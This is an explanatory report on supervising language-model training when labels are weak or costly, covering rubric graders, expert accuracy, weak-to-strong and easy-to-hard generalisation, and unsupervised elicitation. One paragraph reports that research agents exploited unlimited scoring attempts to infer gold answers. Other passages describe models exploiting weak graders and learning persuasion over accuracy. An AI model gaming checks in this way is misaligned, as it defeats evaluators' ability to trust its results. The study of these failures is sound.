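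Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a second grader. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks while the model is learning to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, but nothing in the training reward indicated the peak.

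### Whether progress on checkable tasks carries over

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

The costs described so far give some reason to expect such a gap. A program can make a software task for five cents, and its tests keep working through millions of attempts. A reference answer takes an expert's time, and the grader that uses it becomes less reliable as the model learns to exploit it. But a rejected paper shows only that agents fell short once. To show that the gap is growing, researchers need to repeat the same test over time, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

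Some evidence suggests that training on checkable tasks also improves performance on other tasks. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.9 on four tests of general knowledge and science. A version trained by RLVR on mathematics alone reached 52.6, about two-thirds of the improvement made by RLPR, which was trained on questions from many subjects but not mathematics and reached 56.1. RLPR also improved the model's mathematics, raising its MATH500 score from 63.0% to 78.0%.

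But all of those tests have definite answers, so they show transfer between subjects, not from checkable to open-ended work. Some of the gain may come from Qwen learning to finish its answers, as in the single-problem experiments. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment in which training on both checkable problems and rubric-graded questions worked better than training on either alone. If skill at checkable problems carried over completely to open-ended work, adding the rubric-graded questions should have made little difference.

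Training a model on calculations will probably improve the arithmetic in its financial analyses, but it may not teach the model which risks matter to a particular client. A developer can measure the effect directly by having experts compare the model's responses from before and after training, without knowing which is which. At 15 minutes each and $90 an hour, 200 comparisons cost $4,500 and give a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The experts should judge each response as a whole, because a rubric could hide the same faults in the test as in training.

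## Questions that annotators cannot answer reliably

An expert can supply a gold answer only if they know it or can recognise it. On the hardest questions, experts disagree, take days to reach an answer, or know less than the model. Paying more then buys extra opinions, which may all be wrong. Researchers have found several ways to train strong models on weak labels, easier questions or no labels at all. These methods often work on benchmarks, but none works reliably.

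### How often experts are wrong

GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA, a graduate science test, and has 198 questions. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, reports that specialists with PhDs get about 65% right in their own field, while experts from other fields get 34%. insidejob's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) puts the specialists at 69.7%. In Vals AI's September ranking, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the best model scored 95.45% and ten others scored above 93%.

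According to insidejob, the set of 198 includes only questions that both of the experts who checked them got right. Experts would probably do worse on hard questions that hadn't been filtered this way.

Asking more specialists improves accuracy only modestly. If each specialist is right 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right on 72% of questions, and a majority of five on 76%. At $100 an answer, asking five specialists instead of one costs the developer $500 per question instead of $100, for a gain of 11 percentage points. The real gain is probably smaller, because specialists who learned from the same textbooks tend to share misconceptions.

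Some disagreements between annotators have no correct answer. Two experienced claims handlers may apply different standards of reasonable care, and so disagree about whether a customer took reasonable care of a car. The insurer then has to choose a standard or record the split in opinion, instead of paying for more votes.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

If accurate labels exist but are expensive, a developer can buy a few of them, many less accurate ones, or a mixture. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested how to divide the budget. They priced accurate ("gold") labels at $1 each and less accurate ("weak") labels at 10 cents. A small Qwen model produced the weak labels, and Llama-3-8B trained first on those and then on the gold ones. The tasks were all yes-or-no questions about language.

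The table shows the best accuracy at each budget, with and without two labelled examples in the prompt.

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Ordinary fine-tuning | With two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

With little money, the developer should buy only weak labels, because a few dozen gold ones are too few to train on. With a moderate budget, a mixture works best. At $257, the best split is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 gold ones. If gold labels cost $100 and weak ones $10, the same split would need a budget of about $25,700. With plenty of money, the developer should spend almost all of it on gold labels. At $1,025, weak labels are 30% of the labels but only about 4% of the spending.

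Adding two examples to the prompt raised accuracy most at the $65 budget, by 5 points, and did not raise it at $257. Weak labels on these examples did little harm, but the quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered a great deal. Mallen and Belrose think the examples help by making the task clearer to the model. At $257, choosing gold labels for the questions where the model's predictions were least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%.

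Stronger models need fewer labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, about a thousand gold labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3-8B's knowledge, while GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten.

The expensive labels in this study were the benchmarks' own answers, which the researchers treated as correct. On questions like GPQA's, a specialist's label would be wrong about a third of the time, so even the expensive labels would be unreliable.

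### Training a strong model on weak labels

A model can sometimes learn to answer better than the supervisor that labelled its training data, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by letting a small model stand in for the human supervisor:

1. Fine-tune a small model on gold answers. This is the weak supervisor.
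2. Have it label new questions, and fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold answers, to see how well it could have done.

The share of the performance gap recovered is

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

where the ceiling is the accuracy from step 3. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or one half of the gap.

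The student can outperform its supervisor because it does not have to learn the task from the labels. If a weak supervisor marks solutions to problems like Weng's and makes scattered mistakes, the simplest rule that fits most of its marks is "accept correct solutions", and a strong student can already identify those. But if the supervisor consistently rejects answers written with a dollar sign, the student can learn that rule too.

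GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks when its supervisor was at about the level of GPT-2. In chess, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were closer in ability. On the preference data used to train ChatGPT, students usually recovered only about 10%. This last result is the least encouraging for developers, because comparing responses is the closest of the three tasks to what annotators do in post-training.

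Burns and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when that answer differs from the label. This raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest difference in model size. Because the term strengthens the student's existing predictions, it can also reinforce wrong ones. Mallen and Belrose found that a version of it did not help their smaller models.

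Too much training lets the student copy the supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment requires gold answers. In a later theoretical analysis of small image-type networks, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early and can lose the benefit later. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long, and concludes that the supervisor's quality is one of the main limits.

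*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels still perform worse than those trained on gold answers. It proposes using the model's internal activations to learn which weak labels to trust.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then recovered 97% in a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also carried over to maths and programming. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a program that scored them against the gold answers, and some agents used the scores to work out individual answers. A developer without gold answers could not run such a search. When the team tried one of the agents' other methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data,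 the improvement was half a point, which could have been chance.

### Training on easy questions

Another option is to label only questions that annotators can answer reliably, and hope that the training also improves the model on harder ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalisation. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*.

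They measured difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six tests. Their formula, from educational testing, gives the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly as

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ the question's difficulty. A model two units above a question's difficulty gets it right 88% of the time, and one two units below gets it right 12% of the time. The researchers divided each test into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Most gains were on levels close to the training level. With a larger difference, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the original model.

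This does not settle the matter for someone buying labels. For a buyer, easy questions are the ones annotators find easy, and Kordi and colleagues found little relation between those and the ones models find easy. The questions that annotators can label reliably therefore probably include some that are hard for the model, which should help the buyer. Kordi and colleagues also suggest that earlier results looked better than they were because the "hard" questions in those tests included many that were easy for models.

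The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues used only SFT. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared training methods on planning problems and found that training on 802 simple examples improved performance on harder problems with every method except plain SFT.

Stating the rule in the prompt can help even more. *MetaLint* (2025) trained models to find code that breaks easily checked style rules, then tested them on harder rules. One model was trained on the same 50,000 examples, but with a general request to find problems instead of the specific rule. It scored zero on the harder rules under strict marking. An insurer that trains a model on simple claims should put the relevant rule in every prompt, so that the model practises applying written rules in general, not just those in the training set.

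### Searching for labels that fit together

Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels. It looks for a set of labels that makes sense to the model as a whole. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It scores a labelled set $D$ by how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ for a statement $x_i$ after seeing all the other statements and labels:

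$$\mathcal P(D)=\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Suppose the set has four solutions to arithmetic problems. If the labels follow correctness, the model might predict each one from the other three with 90% probability, for a score of 4 × log 0.9, or −0.42. If the labels are random, the model can predict each one with only 50% probability, for a score of 4 × log 0.5, or −2.77. Labelling every solution "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so ICM subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as accepting both $10 and $12 as Weng's pay.

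Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to about eight examples.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. Fix any contradictions this creates.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. Occasionally keep one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.
5. Repeat, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

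The developer then fine-tunes the model on the finished set. The results below are for Llama models, with GPT-4o's labels for comparison.

| Task | Best available labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a maths solution is correct | 78.1% (gold) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Whether a claim is true or a common misconception | 92.0% (gold) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless | 65.5% (one annotator each) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
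| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (gold) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The last task is the most relevant here, because annotators were bad at it. Five people judged which post a man had written and were right 60% of the time, measured against the bloggers' own profiles. ICM brought out an ability in the model that human labels could not.

Anthropic also used ICM to train a reward model, which scored responses during the reinforcement learning of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and programming. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored both assistants, so the results show agreement with that model rather than with users.

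*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for such results. Labels that fit together are simple to describe in terms of what the model learned from raw text, and preferring simple descriptions helps avoid overfitting.

ICM can only find concepts the model has already learned. In one test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. It could not find the insurer's unpublished claims rules either.

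### Why success on benchmarks may not carry over

The main objection to all these methods is that researchers test them on questions with known answers. They can then pick the version that works, which a developer without answers cannot do. Benchmarks are also tidier than real work. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces less tidy tests for unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods.

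| Difficulty | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Something stands out more than truth | A character in the prompt agrees with one of two maths solutions | Most methods lost over 10 points |
| Something stands out more than truth | Judge whether political statements are factually correct | Nearly all methods followed political leaning instead |
| Nearly all examples are of one kind | Detect malicious computer commands after training on 99% or 100% safe ones | Only easy-to-hard training did well, and only with the larger model |
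| Some questions have no right answer | Maths solutions mixed with political opinions | Methods were about as confident on opinions as on maths |

No method did well on all of them, and combining methods helped only partly. The study tested only prompts and simple classifiers on the model's activations, so fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training might work better. But the researchers point out that a developer with no answers to check against might not notice a failure until it caused serious harm.

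A model supervised by people may also learn to imitate their mistakes instead of giving its own better answer. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but their supervisors were small models, and GPT-4 had not been trained to predict what small models would write. It had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so human supervisors' mistakes may be easier for such a model to learn.

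Their tests may also be too easy because the training text probably contained discussions of similar questions. To partly address this, they trained an image model on labels from AlexNet, a much older and weaker model. The image model had seen no labels during its earlier training, and it still did much better than AlexNet.

It is better to test on questions that annotators get wrong but whose answers are known from another source, such as the bloggers' profiles. An insurer could use old claims that looked genuine until an investigation proved them fraudulent. Mathematicians can build similar tests from machine-checked proofs. Such questions may not represent the rest, since cases that someone eventually resolved may be easier than those still unresolved.

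### Whether a model can help annotators

A developer can try to improve weak labels by giving annotators AI assistants. A model might point out errors in a response, or two models might argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, since judging an argument can be easier than finding the answer.

Mallen and Belrose cite experiments by Khan and colleagues in which more persuasive debaters led a judge with limited information to better decisions. But Canavan and colleagues cite work by another group showing that training on human approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. The results may differ because debaters gain by exposing each other's mistakes, while a single model trained for approval gains by hiding its own.

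Critiques alone have not closed the gap either. Wen and Qiu's team tuned four methods by hand, one of which trained the strong model to write critiques for the weak supervisor. On chat preferences, that method recovered at most 23% of the gap. However, the supervisor was a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and a person might make better use of a critique.

A developer should therefore test an assistant on questions with known answers before relying on it. Annotators would answer some questions alone and others with the assistant's help, and rate their confidence in each answer. If help raised their accuracy from 65% to 68% but their confidence from 70% to 90%, it would mostly have made them overconfident. Suppose two different annotators answered each of 300 questions, one alone and one with help. At 20 minutes and $30 per answer, the test would cost $18,000 and measure the change in accuracy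 to within about eight percentage points.

The test should include some deliberately wrong advice from the assistant. If annotators accept 95% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, $J$ is only 0.15, and a model trained on their verdicts could learn which errors they accept.
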